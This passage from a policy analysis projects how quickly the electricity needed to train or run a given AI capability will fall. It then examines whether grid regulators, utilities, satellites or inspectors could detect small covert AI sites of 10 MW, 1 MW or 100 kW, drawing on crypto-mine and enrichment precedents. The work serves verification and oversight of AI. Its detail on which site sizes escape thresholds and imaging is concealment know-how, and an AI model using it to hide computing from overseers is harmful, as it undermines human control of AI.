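A developer can also split a training run among several sites, which lowers the power needed at each site but not the total. Google has trained models across more than one campus, and NVIDIA has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI's study of decentralized training, published in October 2025, describes how a 10 GW run could be split among data centres beside 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, linked by a 4,800 km ring of optical fibre.

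Every site holds the whole model and processes its own share of the training text. After each step, the sites combine their results and update their copies of the weights together. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters and needs about 1.8 million of these updates, so a 100-day run leaves a little under five seconds for each. To keep the delay below 5%, the sites have to combine their results within a quarter of a second.

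At 16 bits per parameter, each exchange sends about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 10^15 bits) over every link in the ring. A connection of 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of the large transatlantic cable MAREA, would do that in 190 milliseconds, and the distance would add another 24 milliseconds. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for laying fibre and $120 million for switches. Building the data centres would cost about $90 billion, so the network adds less than 1%. The run would take at most five days longer.

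The study shows that a local power shortage is unlikely to stop a large company. But the study's sites each have 300 to 800 MW available, so even the smallest would be more than enough for the entire 200 MW example. Epoch AI says that a plan with more than 1,000 sites would need different methods and bring little benefit, except perhaps concealment.

The same figures show why the design doesn't work with small sites. In a ring, the traffic on each link depends on the size of the model and barely on the size of the site, so a one-megawatt hall would need the same 6-petabit connections as a 400 MW campus. The hall would have room for five of the server racks in the plan, and their network ports together carry 144 terabits a second, about a fortieth of one link. Ten thousand such halls would need about $50 billion worth of switches. Passing the data through that many switches would also take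 0.28 seconds in each direction, already more than the time allowed.

Networks of small sites must exchange data less often than a single data centre does. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reviews methods that let each site take up to 500 training steps alone before it shares a compressed result. This makes training less efficient. Going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data centre. A 200 MW run would then become a 1,200 MW run, with each site drawing 120 kW.

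Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because most of the work is generating attempts at problems, which a copy of the model can still do when it is a few updates old. For INTELLECT-2, the American company Prime Intellect collected attempts from more than 800 machines to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines that generated the attempts used about four times as much compute as those that updated the weights.

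The largest pre-training runs distributed over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2025, about a thousandth of what the biggest companies used. One megawatt of H100s in a single building could do the largest of these runs in under a month, so a hidden project would not yet have gained more from such a network than from one small data hall. The networks were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, and would catch up in five and a half years if both rates held. Epoch AI does not expect that to happen this decade, mainly because it doubts that the networks can gather enough chips.

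## Projecting the power needed for a fixed capability

The yearly gains from chips and from algorithms multiply. If chips do 1.4 times as much computation per joule each year, and a fixed capability takes a third as much computation, its energy falls by a factor of 4.2 a year. The power also depends on how many copies of the model run and how hard each one works. One formula combines all of this:

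P(t) = P₀ × N × W / (h × a)^t

- P(t) is the continuous power the capability takes at its site after t years.
- P₀ is the power it takes at the start.
- N is the number of copies running in year t, divided by the number at the start.
- W is the change in computation per task for reasons other than better algorithms, such as longer reasoning.
- h is the hardware gain, the yearly factor by which chips do more computation per joule.
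- a is the algorithmic gain, the yearly factor by which the capability takes less computation.

Solving for t gives the number of years until the power falls to a target P:

t = ln(P₀ × N × W / P) / ln(h × a)

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes a simpler projection of the same kind. At a threefold yearly gain, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024. At 1.4 kW per chip, the power needed would fall from 14 MW to about 1.5 MW. The example counts the same type of chip in both years, and a 1.4-fold yearly hardware gain would lower the power further, to about 0.8 MW.

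### Training runs

For a single training run, N is 1, and W is 1 as long as the recipe stays the same. The 5 × 10^26 FLOP run, about the size of Grok 4's, initially needs 200 MW for 100 days on H100s. Reaching 10 MW requires a 20-fold reduction. With h = 1.4 and a = 3, that takes ln(20) / ln(4.2), or 2.1 years.

New capabilities will probably need much more power when they first appear. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from an American electricity research institute, forecasts that the largest training runs will draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030, according to S&P Global. The table therefore includes a capability that first appears in a 5 GW run. All the times were calculated for this report using the formula and are not published forecasts.

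| Algorithmic gain a year | Combined with chips | 200 MW to 10 MW | 200 MW to 1 MW | 5 GW to 10 MW | 5 GW to 1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.4 | 8.9 years | 16 years | 18 years | 25 years |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.9 years | 5.1 years | 6.0 years | 8.3 years |
| 3 | 4.2 | 2.1 years | 3.7 years | 4.3 years | 5.9 years |
| 6 | 8.4 | 1.4 years | 2.5 years | 2.9 years | 4.0 years |
| 10 | 14 | 1.1 years | 2.0 years | 2.4 years | 3.2 years |

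The rows for 3 and 6 have the best support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools four estimates into a 2.5-fold annual gain, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5, though half the weight goes to inference prices. At 1.5-fold, the 200 MW run would need seven years to reach 1 MW.

Grok 4 came out in July 2025. With a threefold gain, a 10 MW site could train a model as capable as Grok 4 in 100 days from about the autumn of 2027, and a 1 MW site could do so from early 2029. With a sixfold gain, the dates are around the end of 2026 and the start of 2028.

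Past models offer a rough check on the formula. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training run drew 19 MW and that the run for DeepSeek-V3, which came out 21 months later, drew 2.7 MW. If the power needed falls by a factor of 4.2 a year, the formula gives 1.5 MW for a model as good as GPT-4 after 21 months. DeepSeek-V3 beats GPT-4 on most tests, so its higher figure is not surprising. One pair of models can't confirm a rate, and the two runs differed in length.

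The time depends on the logarithm of the starting power, P₀, so errors in P₀ matter less than they seem to. Doubling P₀ adds two years if only chips improve, but six months at a combined gain of 4.2 times a year. The hardware rate matters little for the same reason. Lowering it from 1.4 to 1.28, the rate for 8-bit arithmetic from the H100 to Rubin, lengthens the time from 3.7 years to 3.9.

At a combined gain of 4.2, the best run length on a fixed power supply is about eight months. Training for that long instead of 100 days would let a 1 MW site finish only about three months sooner.

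The power of frontier training runs grows by a factor of 2.1 a year, while the power needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 4.2 a year. The later a capability first appears, therefore, the longer its power requirement also takes to fall to 1 MW, by about half a year for each year of delay.

### From one server to thousands of agents

The power needed to run a model is calculated separately. One copy of a trillion-parameter model draws about 17 kW on a single server, already far below a megawatt. Only a great many copies together need more than a megawatt, and the number of copies, N, affects the total more than any other term.

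Judging by Hausfather's logs, an agent working continuously in a shared data centre draws about 2.4 kW, with a range of 1 to 4.7 kW. The next table uses this figure with an annual hardware gain of 1.2 times, because memory bandwidth improves slowly, and an annual algorithmic gain of 3 times, because small models do worse on long tasks. The combined gain is 3.6 times a year. These figures are also this report's own calculations.

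| What is running | Now | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy on one server | 17 kW | 1.3 kW | 0.1 kW |
| 1,000 agents | 2.4 MW | 190 kW | 14 kW |
| 10,000 agents | 24 MW | 1.9 MW | 140 kW |
| 100,000 agents | 240 MW | 19 MW | 1.4 MW |

If efficiency improves each year at the upper end of the evidence, by a factor of 1.4 for hardware and 5 for algorithms, the power needed to run 10,000 agents would fall to half a megawatt in two years. If only hardware improves, by a factor of 1.2 a year, they would still draw 17 MW after two years.

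The first row is the least certain, because the memory a single copy needs may shrink more slowly than the computation it needs. The rows for agents assume a busy site where many agents share each copy of the weights.

The pace at which agents work affects their power draw as much as several years of efficiency progress. At the slower pace that the forum post on large-scale inference took from industry data, an agent averages 66 watts over a working day, so ten thousand would draw about 0.7 MW now. A small data hall may therefore already have enough power for a threat that needs many slow agents.

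### What pushes the figure back up

Each tenfold increase in N or W delays the date when the power needed falls to a given level by 1.8 years at the inference rate of 3.6 times per year, and by 1.6 years at the training rate of 4.2 times per year.

W rises most often because models reason for longer. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of running frontier models on benchmarks has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models are bigger and reason for longer. It associates about half the measured progress on GPQA-Diamond with higher spending per answer, but a much smaller share of the progress on competition mathematics and software engineering. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task testing its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. If electricity made up 1 to 2% of that, as estimated for GPT-4.1, each puzzle took 300 to 600 kWh, which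 an average American household uses in 10 to 20 days.

Smaller models may also have to reason for longer to match larger ones. Qwen3 30B-A3B uses a twenty-fourth as many parameters per token as the older model it beat, but the computation per task fell only about 3.4-fold because its output was longer. W should include those extra tokens if the algorithmic gain a was measured from model size or the price per token, but not if it was measured from the price of a whole benchmark, which already includes them.

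Running an agent faster also takes more power. In the worked example of Mistral Large 3, an agent that has the whole server to itself instead of sharing it with 99 others works at most about 16 times as fast but uses 100 times as much power. This matters for any danger that depends on outpacing human defenders.

The number of copies may grow because each copy needs less power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats efficiency gains as population growth for AI workers, since the same chips can run more of them. One megawatt runs about 400 agents at full speed today. If efficiency improves 3.6-fold a year, it would run about 5,200 in two years and 67,000 in four. Someone with a hidden site might prefer running more agents to cutting the electricity bill, in which case the site's power use would not fall.

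More copies may not make up for less ability. The same paper criticises earlier models of AI research in which enough first-year students could replace one outstanding researcher. In its own model, some tasks remain beyond an AI system no matter how many copies run, and parallel researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Running many copies is therefore most useful for work that splits into separate pieces, such as sending fraudulent messages or probing a long list of computers for weaknesses.

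For training, the main addition to the estimate is the work before the final run. Ostrovsky reports that final runs accounted for less than a quarter of research and development computation at OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. A project that had to repeat all of that work would need at least four times the computation of the final run alone, which adds about a year to the projection at a combined gain of 4.2 times a year. Copying published methods would avoid much of that work.

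### Errors that spoil a projection

Falling prices already reflect hardware improvements, so a projection that combines price data with a separate hardware trend can count those improvements twice. *The Price of Progress* estimates how much algorithms contribute to the 5- to 10-fold yearly fall in the price of a given benchmark score. It uses only open-weight models, which should sell at thin margins because any company can host them, and divides out the fall in hardware prices. This leaves a yearly decline of about 3-fold from algorithms.

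Someone who treated the full tenfold fall as the algorithmic gain and then multiplied it by 1.4 for chips would expect a hundredfold saving in 1.7 years, but with the threefold gain it takes 3.2 years. Estimating the gain from per-token prices can lead to much larger errors. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites price falls of 9- to 900-fold a year and attributes part of them to cheaper hardware, pricing decisions and extra training computation.

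The threefold figure is approximate. It comes from prices between April 2024 and November 2025, and it removes hardware progress measured per dollar, whereas a power estimate would need it measured per watt. *The Price of Progress* compares the figure with the 3.1-fold gain in *Intelligence per Watt*, but that gain took two years, which is about 1.8-fold a year. The rate also varies with the level of performance. The price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA-Diamond scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest. A projection for a particular capability could be wrong by years if it uses the average.

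Using training gains in place of inference gains also makes the projected power fall too fast. With the sixfold training gain and a hardware gain of 1.4, the power needed for 10,000 agents would seem to drop from 24 MW to 1 MW in a year and a half, but with the inference rates it takes two and a half years.

Some savings also move computation from inference to training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that training a smaller model for longer can cut inference computation tenfold, but takes 10 to 100 times the training computation. At a combined gain of 4.2 times a year, that extra training would delay a small site by 1.6 to 3.2 years. The model that takes the least computation to train is usually not the one that takes the least to run, and a projection that combines the lowest training figure with the lowest inference figure does not describe any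 existing model.

Small errors in the yearly rate grow quickly over long periods. Over ten years, a yearly gain of 4.2 times compounds to a factor of 1.7 million, which would reduce the power needed for the 200 MW training run to about 120 watts. A yearly gain of 8.4 times would reduce it to a tenth of a watt. The evidence supports neither power projection. The threefold estimate for pre-training rests on 11 years of data, but the higher estimates mostly rest on two or three years.

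Rates can change within that time. Ho and colleagues estimated that the growth of frontier capability nearly doubled after April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their scale. A forecast made that September would have been too low, probably because reasoning models were about to arrive. But their method is a weak test, because it also found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

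The gain could also slow. Gundlach and colleagues find that the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text may account for most of the efficiency progress between 2017 and 2023. Because both help more in larger runs, slower growth in computation could also slow the gains from algorithms. In the extreme case where only the gains that don't depend on scale continued, algorithms would add 9% a year, based on their estimate. The power needed for the 200 MW run would then take about 12 years to fall to 1 MW.

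On the other hand, AI systems may speed up the research that makes AI more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that much of this research is intellectual work that AI could automate fairly early. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* simulated this feedback with 200,000 random combinations of inputs, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of them. The paper warns against reading this figure as a probability, but the result shows that efficiency could start improving much faster. The paper also names the rate of efficiency progress as by far the largest source of uncertainty. The times in the training table are therefore most useful for the next three to five years.

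### Why total AI power keeps growing

AI as a whole is using far more power each year, even though the power needed for a fixed capability is projected to fall. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw about 30 GW if they ran at full power, nearly as much as New York State uses at its peak. The estimate multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to include servers, cooling and other equipment. It measures capacity, so actual consumption is lower.

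The largest sites are growing quickly too. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 MW for its computing equipment alone. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should have more than twice as much in 2028.

Efficiency has improved throughout this growth. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site doubles every seven months, and the record for power every ten months. These rates equal 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold growth a year, so computation per watt at the largest sites grows about 1.4-fold a year, which matches the 40% hardware gain. Epoch AI also finds that each year, the computation used in training runs grew about fourfold while their power only doubled. Over ten years, more efficient chips contributed a factor of 12 to the difference, lower numerical precision a factor of 8, and longer runs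 a factor of 4.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown explain how both trends can be true. They describe a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the money spent on training computation and f improves each year. As f improves, a developer can get the same performance for less money (the access effect) or better performance for the same money (the performance effect). *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had already made the same distinction for training data.

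The largest developers use the performance effect and also raise their spending, because better models bring in more customers. Economists call this a rebound, where cheaper use leads to so much more use that the total does not fall. The access effect makes older capabilities cheaper for everyone else. According to Pilz and colleagues, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That 200-fold fall took four years, about as long as the fall from 200 MW to 1 MW in the table, though it is in dollars and for a much easier task.

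The same arithmetic applies to power. Suppose a capability first appears in a 200 MW run, frontier power grows 2.1-fold a year, and combined efficiency improves 4.2-fold a year. Four years later, the newest frontier run draws 3.9 GW, and a developer could reproduce the old capability with 0.6 MW. A record of total consumption would show the growth in frontier power but not the fall in power needed for the old capability.

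The rebound does affect what small sites are likely to do, because an operator with one megawatt can use each year's gains to train or run a better model, just as the large companies do. The site's capability then rises while its power stays the same. Pilz and colleagues note that leaders keep their advantage only while better performance is possible and useful. If models above some level of capability are no more effective at a dangerous task, smaller developers can catch up completely on that task.

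### The level at which a system becomes dangerous

P₀ should be the power at which a dangerous capability first appears, but nobody knows that value. Pilz and colleagues point out that measures such as prediction error improve smoothly, while the ability to solve a particular real-world problem may emerge abruptly and is harder to predict. A model could match an earlier one on every benchmark in this field without anyone knowing whether either could carry out a serious attack.

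Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what a score of 3 on their capability scale means. They can convert scores into the length of the tasks a model completes, and a simple extrapolation gives tasks of 17 weeks by October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. But no particular task length marks the point where a system becomes dangerous, and different dangers would have different thresholds.

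The projected dates depend heavily on the capability threshold. If models at Grok 4's level were already dangerous, a one-megawatt site could train one from about early 2029, assuming a threefold algorithmic gain. If the danger first appears in a 5 GW run around 2030, the date is about 2036. That seven-year difference is much larger than the one or two years separating the dates for a threefold and a sixfold gain.

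## Which electric loads are noticed, and by whom

A utility connects a site that draws a megawatt, installs a meter and bills somebody every month. A deliberate power cut could still be difficult because the people able to disconnect the site may not know what it is.

Utilities meter almost every customer. Before connecting a load above a certain size, engineers also model its effect on nearby lines and generators. Hardly anyone goes on to identify a load as AI, because few rules require anyone to report what a customer's computers are for.

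### What a grid operator sees and what a utility sees

A transmission operator runs the high-voltage network that carries power over long distances. It tracks the flow through its lines and substations, where transformers lower the voltage for local delivery. A customer drawing 1 MW is usually on the local side of a substation, so the operator sees it only as a small part of the substation's total. PJM, the operator for much of the Midwest and the East Coast of the United States, expects its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, 30 GW of it from data centres. A 1 MW customer would account for 0.003% of that growth.

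Even the largest sites are not fully visible to the operator. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, told PJM to defend its rules for large customers or change them. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) raises the concern that those rules do not require hourly forecasts or live measurements from large loads, or equipment that would let PJM disconnect them remotely in an emergency. PJM would normally have to instruct the utility that serves the site to disconnect it.

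The local utility knows much more about a small customer. It has a name, an address, the size of the connection and a meter, which often records consumption at least every hour. Many commercial customers pay both for the energy they use and for their highest demand in the month, and those two numbers give the load factor:

load factor = energy used / (peak demand × hours)

A computing site that draws a steady 1 MW uses about 730 megawatt-hours in a month and has a load factor close to 1. An office with the same peak that empties every evening might use half as much. A utility could therefore identify flat loads from records it already has. It has little reason to try as long as the customer pays and the local equipment can handle the load. A flat load could also come from many things besides AI.

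These records are also scattered, because FERC leaves the regulation of retail service to the states and some 3,000 American utilities each hold the data on their own customers.

### The rules in late 2026

Most US thresholds for classing an electric load as large lie between 20 and 75 MW. Texas set the highest of these in Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law on connection standards for loads of 75 MW or more. In October 2025 the US Energy Department asked FERC to consider national rules for large loads, which the department generally defined as those above 20 MW, according to FERC. In its June order, FERC instead suggested a threshold of 50 MW at a single site, connected at more than 69 kilovolts. Utilities and state officials cited in the order had proposed thresholds between 20 and 100 MW.

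Grid operators have mostly followed FERC's figure. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), a law firm's review of their proposals, describes a 50 MW definition of a large load for New York. The definition counts separate sites as one load if they are within two miles and two electrical connection points of each other.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, comes closer to singling out AI. In August, NERC (2026) proposed registering the owners and operators of "computational loads", which include both data centres and cryptocurrency mines. Texas RE, NERC's regional body in Texas, told its members that the April draft criteria covered loads of at least 20 MW, connected at 60 kV or more, with at least 1 MW of computing. NERC (2026) gave much the same criteria in an alert to the industry.

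The standards that moved forward in the autumn have a higher threshold and would apply to computational loads of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above, Walton (2026) reported in October in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. FERC (2026) had ordered NERC to file standards by the end of the year. NERC sent its proposals to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

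All of these limits exist to keep the grid stable. A large data centre can drop hundreds of megawatts of demand within seconds, for example by switching to its own backup supply, and the grid has to absorb the difference. PJM proposed new requirements for large computing loads after an incident on 22 July 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. A 1 MW site can't cause a swing that large, so a reliability regulator has no reason to lower its limits as AI becomes more efficient.

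Since 12 October 2026, utilities have also had to report to PJM's Large Load Registry customers that use large amounts of power at a single site, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. In a November filing, PJM proposed a threshold of 50 MW at one location. It would record each large customer's existing service as a baseline and study any increase above it.

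The registry gives PJM information but little new authority. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that FERC turned down PJM's plan to cut back large loads that lack matching new generation, partly because the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction. In a shortage, the states decide which customers lose power first.

Some governments and utilities set much lower limits because they have other reasons to track computing. The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report their energy use and other figures every year, with an exemption for defence and civil protection. Hydro-Québec, a Canadian public utility, has a separate category for blockchain computing, including cryptocurrency mining, that starts at 50 kW.

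The table converts each limit into a number of DGX B200 servers, each of which can hold a trillion-parameter model. It uses 17.2 kW of site power per server at full load, or 14.3 kW for the European rule, which counts only the computing equipment.

| Rule or category | Applies from | Kind of load | DGX B200 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW | any | about 4,400 |
| FERC's suggested definition | 50 MW, above 69 kV | any new commercial or industrial load | about 2,900 |
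| NERC's proposed standards | 50 MW, at 100 kV or above | computing | about 2,900 |
| US Energy Department's proposal | above 20 MW | any | about 1,200 |
| EU reporting duty | 500 kW | data centres | 35 |
| Hydro-Québec's category | 50 kW | blockchain computing | 3 |

None of these rules separates AI from other computing, but the European and Canadian examples show that authorities can ask about computing loads as small as a small data hall or even a single rack. The European and Canadian rules depend largely on operators reporting honestly, so they are more useful for listing legitimate sites than for finding illegitimate ones. A training run that needs 200 MW today is projected to need less than FERC's 50 MW threshold in about a year and less than the European limit in about four.

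### What else draws a megawatt

Ordinary buildings draw more power than most people would guess. The next table gives the rough average power draw of hypothetical, typical sites, calculated from round figures for energy use per square metre or per tonne of metal.

| Site | Assumed size and yearly use | Average power | Servers with the same draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office building | 10,000 m² at 160 kWh per m² | 180 kW | 11 |
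| Supermarket | 4,500 m² at 540 kWh per m² | 280 kW | 16 |
| Large hospital | 50,000 m² at 320 kWh per m² | 1.8 MW | 106 |
| Steel mill with electric furnaces | 1 million tonnes at 500 kWh per tonne | 57 MW | 3,300 |
| Aluminium smelter | 250,000 tonnes at 14,000 kWh per tonne | 400 MW | 23,000 |

A container with 100 H100-equivalents draws about half as much power as the office building. A 1 MW data hall draws more than the supermarket but less than the hospital. A 10 MW site draws more than ordinary shops and offices, though factories and large campuses also reach that level.

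The averages don't show how much demand varies over the day. The office may draw twice its average on a hot afternoon and very little at night, while the supermarket's refrigerators run around the clock. Size alone can't distinguish a computing site from its neighbours, but its daily pattern of demand can distinguish it from many of them.

### Detection at 10 MW, 1 MW and 100 kW

*How to Catch a GPU* is the most direct study of how small a site can be before outsiders can no longer identify it. Koopmanschap and Barten asked what would distinguish a site of 10 MW, 1 MW or 100 kW from ordinary buildings, first in satellite or aerial images and then in electricity records.

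Cooling equipment is the most useful thing to look for from above. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a 10 MW site has to remove about 10 MW of heat. At that size, operators use tall arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. The computers fit into roughly 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of big towers beside such a small building looks unusual.

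A 1 MW site uses air-cooled chillers instead of the cooling towers found at larger sites. The chillers are long boxes on the roof or on a pad outside, and they look unremarkable on a commercial building. A 100 kW container has two to six cooling units, whose outdoor condensers resemble ordinary commercial air conditioning.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | How common it is on US commercial buildings | Known data centres worldwide |
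|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers, large water-cooled chillers | towers on 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m² | 335–1,325 above this size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space | no direct count |
| 100 | 100 kW | outdoor condensers | packaged units on 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space | 10,000–30,000 above this size |

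The counts of data centres come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. They gave the figure for sites above 10 MW as a 70% confidence interval, and thought this figure was probably too low because they lacked data on many company-run and Chinese facilities. The number of sites above 1 MW must fall between the two counts.

AI facilities are also becoming harder to distinguish in electricity records. A utility can easily see a steady 10 MW load, but smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital or university campuses, and cryptocurrency mines can look much the same. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even at 10 MW, a load's size does not identify it as AI.

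Loads comparable to a 1 MW site include large hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration. A 100 kW site is one of the millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States.

### How firm the 10 MW line is

Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection mostly reliable above 10 MW. They base this on reasoning about cooling equipment and on the researcher Joshua Clymer's image classifier, which distinguishes data centres from other buildings. The classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

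Four misses are weak evidence of how well the method works on small sites. A classifier that detects half of such sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier's real limit could lie anywhere in that range. This adds about ten months of uncertainty to the timetable, because that is how long the power needed for a fixed capability would take to fall from 10 MW to 3.2 MW at the rate projected for training.

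Besides finding every large site, a search must avoid flagging too many other buildings. If a program examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, investigators would have 10,000 false alarms to check. A state looking for a handful of sites needs a much lower false-alarm rate or a second way to narrow the list.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW line rests on a single analysis. It shows that public methods can detect a site of that size, but it does not establish the smallest site that anyone could find. More effort might reveal smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research does not reflect. Deliberate concealment makes sites of every size harder to detect, and the paper does not rule out hidden sites of 10 to 100 MW.

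### What could lower the line

A utility's records offer the best chance of finding smaller sites. Screening customers by load factor would remove most offices, schools and shops, because their demand falls at night. It would leave hospitals, cold stores, telephone exchanges and every ordinary data centre.

Power per square metre could separate computing from most of these. Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW site occupies about 2,000 square metres, or 5,000 watts per square metre. The supermarket in the earlier table averages 62 watts per square metre and the office 18. If a utility combined its bills with property records, a building used mainly for AI would stand out, even at 1 MW, because it would use about 80 times as much power per square metre as the supermarket. Some factories also use a lot of power in a small space, but they are fewer and easier to check. Only a trial on real customer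 records would show how many false alarms the method produces.

All of this requires the utility's cooperation. A government can usually get that at home through a court order or a new law, but it can't expect a utility in a rival country to cooperate. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten value satellites as a first filter despite their limits.

Combining independent methods helps far more than improving either one. If electricity records and images each wrongly flag 1% of a million buildings, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag only about 100 buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the two methods as independent because a building can look normal and still draw an unusual amount of power, but this probably doesn't hold for some buildings. A cold-storage warehouse has both flat demand and a lot of cooling equipment, so both methods would tend to flag it, and the real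 list would be longer than 100.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* combines satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, regulatory filings and data on chips to estimate the computing equipment at one Nebraska site at 237 MW. Epoch AI has located about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips by cataloguing sites in this way. The other 85% are not necessarily hard to find, because the project looked only for large sites and used only public sources. But smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer documents, and each one takes roughly as much work to confirm as a large one.

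The literature on verifying AI agreements treats searches for data centre buildings as only partly reliable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that covert data centres may be hard to detect and favours tracking chips. It adds that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites, such as ones with 5,000 chips, because several could work together on one training run. At 1 to 1.4 kW per chip, a site of that size draws 5 to 7 MW, which is below the threshold for reliable detection by satellite.

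According to the same work, inspectors facing a well-resourced state would probably find it difficult to tell what known chips are doing from measurements such as power use, though temporary access to the code for comparison would make it easier. A utility meter outside the building gives much less detail than sensors next to the chips. Its readings might support a suspicion that the building contains computers, but they are unlikely to show that those computers are running a dangerous model.

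*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Three use hardware on or near the chips, and three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper includes satellite images and open sources only as less robust supplements. The proposal covers work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so its optimistic conclusions apply to sites of at least a few megawatts.

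The layers that rely on people are promising for small sites because they don't depend on a building's appearance or its electricity bill. But Baker and colleagues note that whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. A gigawatt campus has thousands of builders, suppliers and technicians who might talk, while a single container could have a staff of two or three.

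### What gave illegal cryptocurrency mines away

Searches for illegal cryptocurrency mines are the closest real test of these ideas, because a mine is also a room full of specialised computers that run day and night. Police and utilities have found thousands of them.

In May 2021, police in the West Midlands of England raided an industrial unit they believed was a cannabis farm. They had seen people come and go at odd hours, noticed wiring and ventilation ducts, and detected a strong heat source with a drone. Inside, they found about 100 computers mining bitcoin on stolen electricity. The police could tell from outside that something unusual was going on, but they learned what it was only when they went in.

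In 2019 police in the Chinese city of Zhenjiang seized about 4,000 cryptocurrency mining machines after the local power company reported suspicious electricity use. At roughly 1.4 kW each, the machines would have drawn between 5 and 6 MW, a load too small for satellite detection to be reliable.

Utilities can also find much smaller computing loads, including large numbers below 100 kW. Malaysia's energy ministry reported in late 2025 that cryptocurrency miners had stolen about 4.6 billion ringgit worth of electricity from the national utility since 2020, at 13,827 addresses. That is about 330,000 ringgit per address, or about 740,000 kWh at an assumed price of 0.45 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, which is equal to a steady 84 kW for a year.

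The miners in China and Malaysia were stealing electricity, which gave the utilities a clue they would not get from a hidden AI site that paid its bills in full. A utility can compare the power it sends down a line with the power it bills to the customers on that line, and investigate where there is a persistent gap.

Other cryptocurrency mines were found because someone noticed signs of them or knew about them. In 2021 the facilities director of a school in Cohasset, Massachusetts, found mining computers in a crawl space after spotting out-of-place wires and ducts. Iran's state power company has offered the public cash rewards for reporting illegal mines. Such clues don't depend on the operator stealing electricity, so they could also help find a small AI site, but they are hard to plan for.

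These cases suggest that 10 MW is not a firm lower limit for detection. But they don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many mines went unnoticed in the same years. Many of the mines that were found had run for months or years, and a delay that is acceptable for stolen electricity may be far too long for a dangerous AI system.

### Uranium enrichment

Efficiency gains have already made one dangerous technology, uranium enrichment, harder to find. The first large enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers and takes a lot of electricity. France's diffusion plant at Tricastin needed most of the output of three nuclear reactors. The centrifuge plant that replaced it uses about a fiftieth as much electricity.

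A diffusion plant needs a power supply that is hard to overlook, but a small centrifuge plant uses no more electricity than many ordinary factories and is compact enough to fit underground or among other industrial buildings. The two best-known secret centrifuge sites, both in Iran, became publicly known through disclosures rather than their electricity use. An Iranian opposition group revealed Natanz in 2002. The American, British and French governments announced Fordow in 2009, after their intelligence agencies had watched it for some time.

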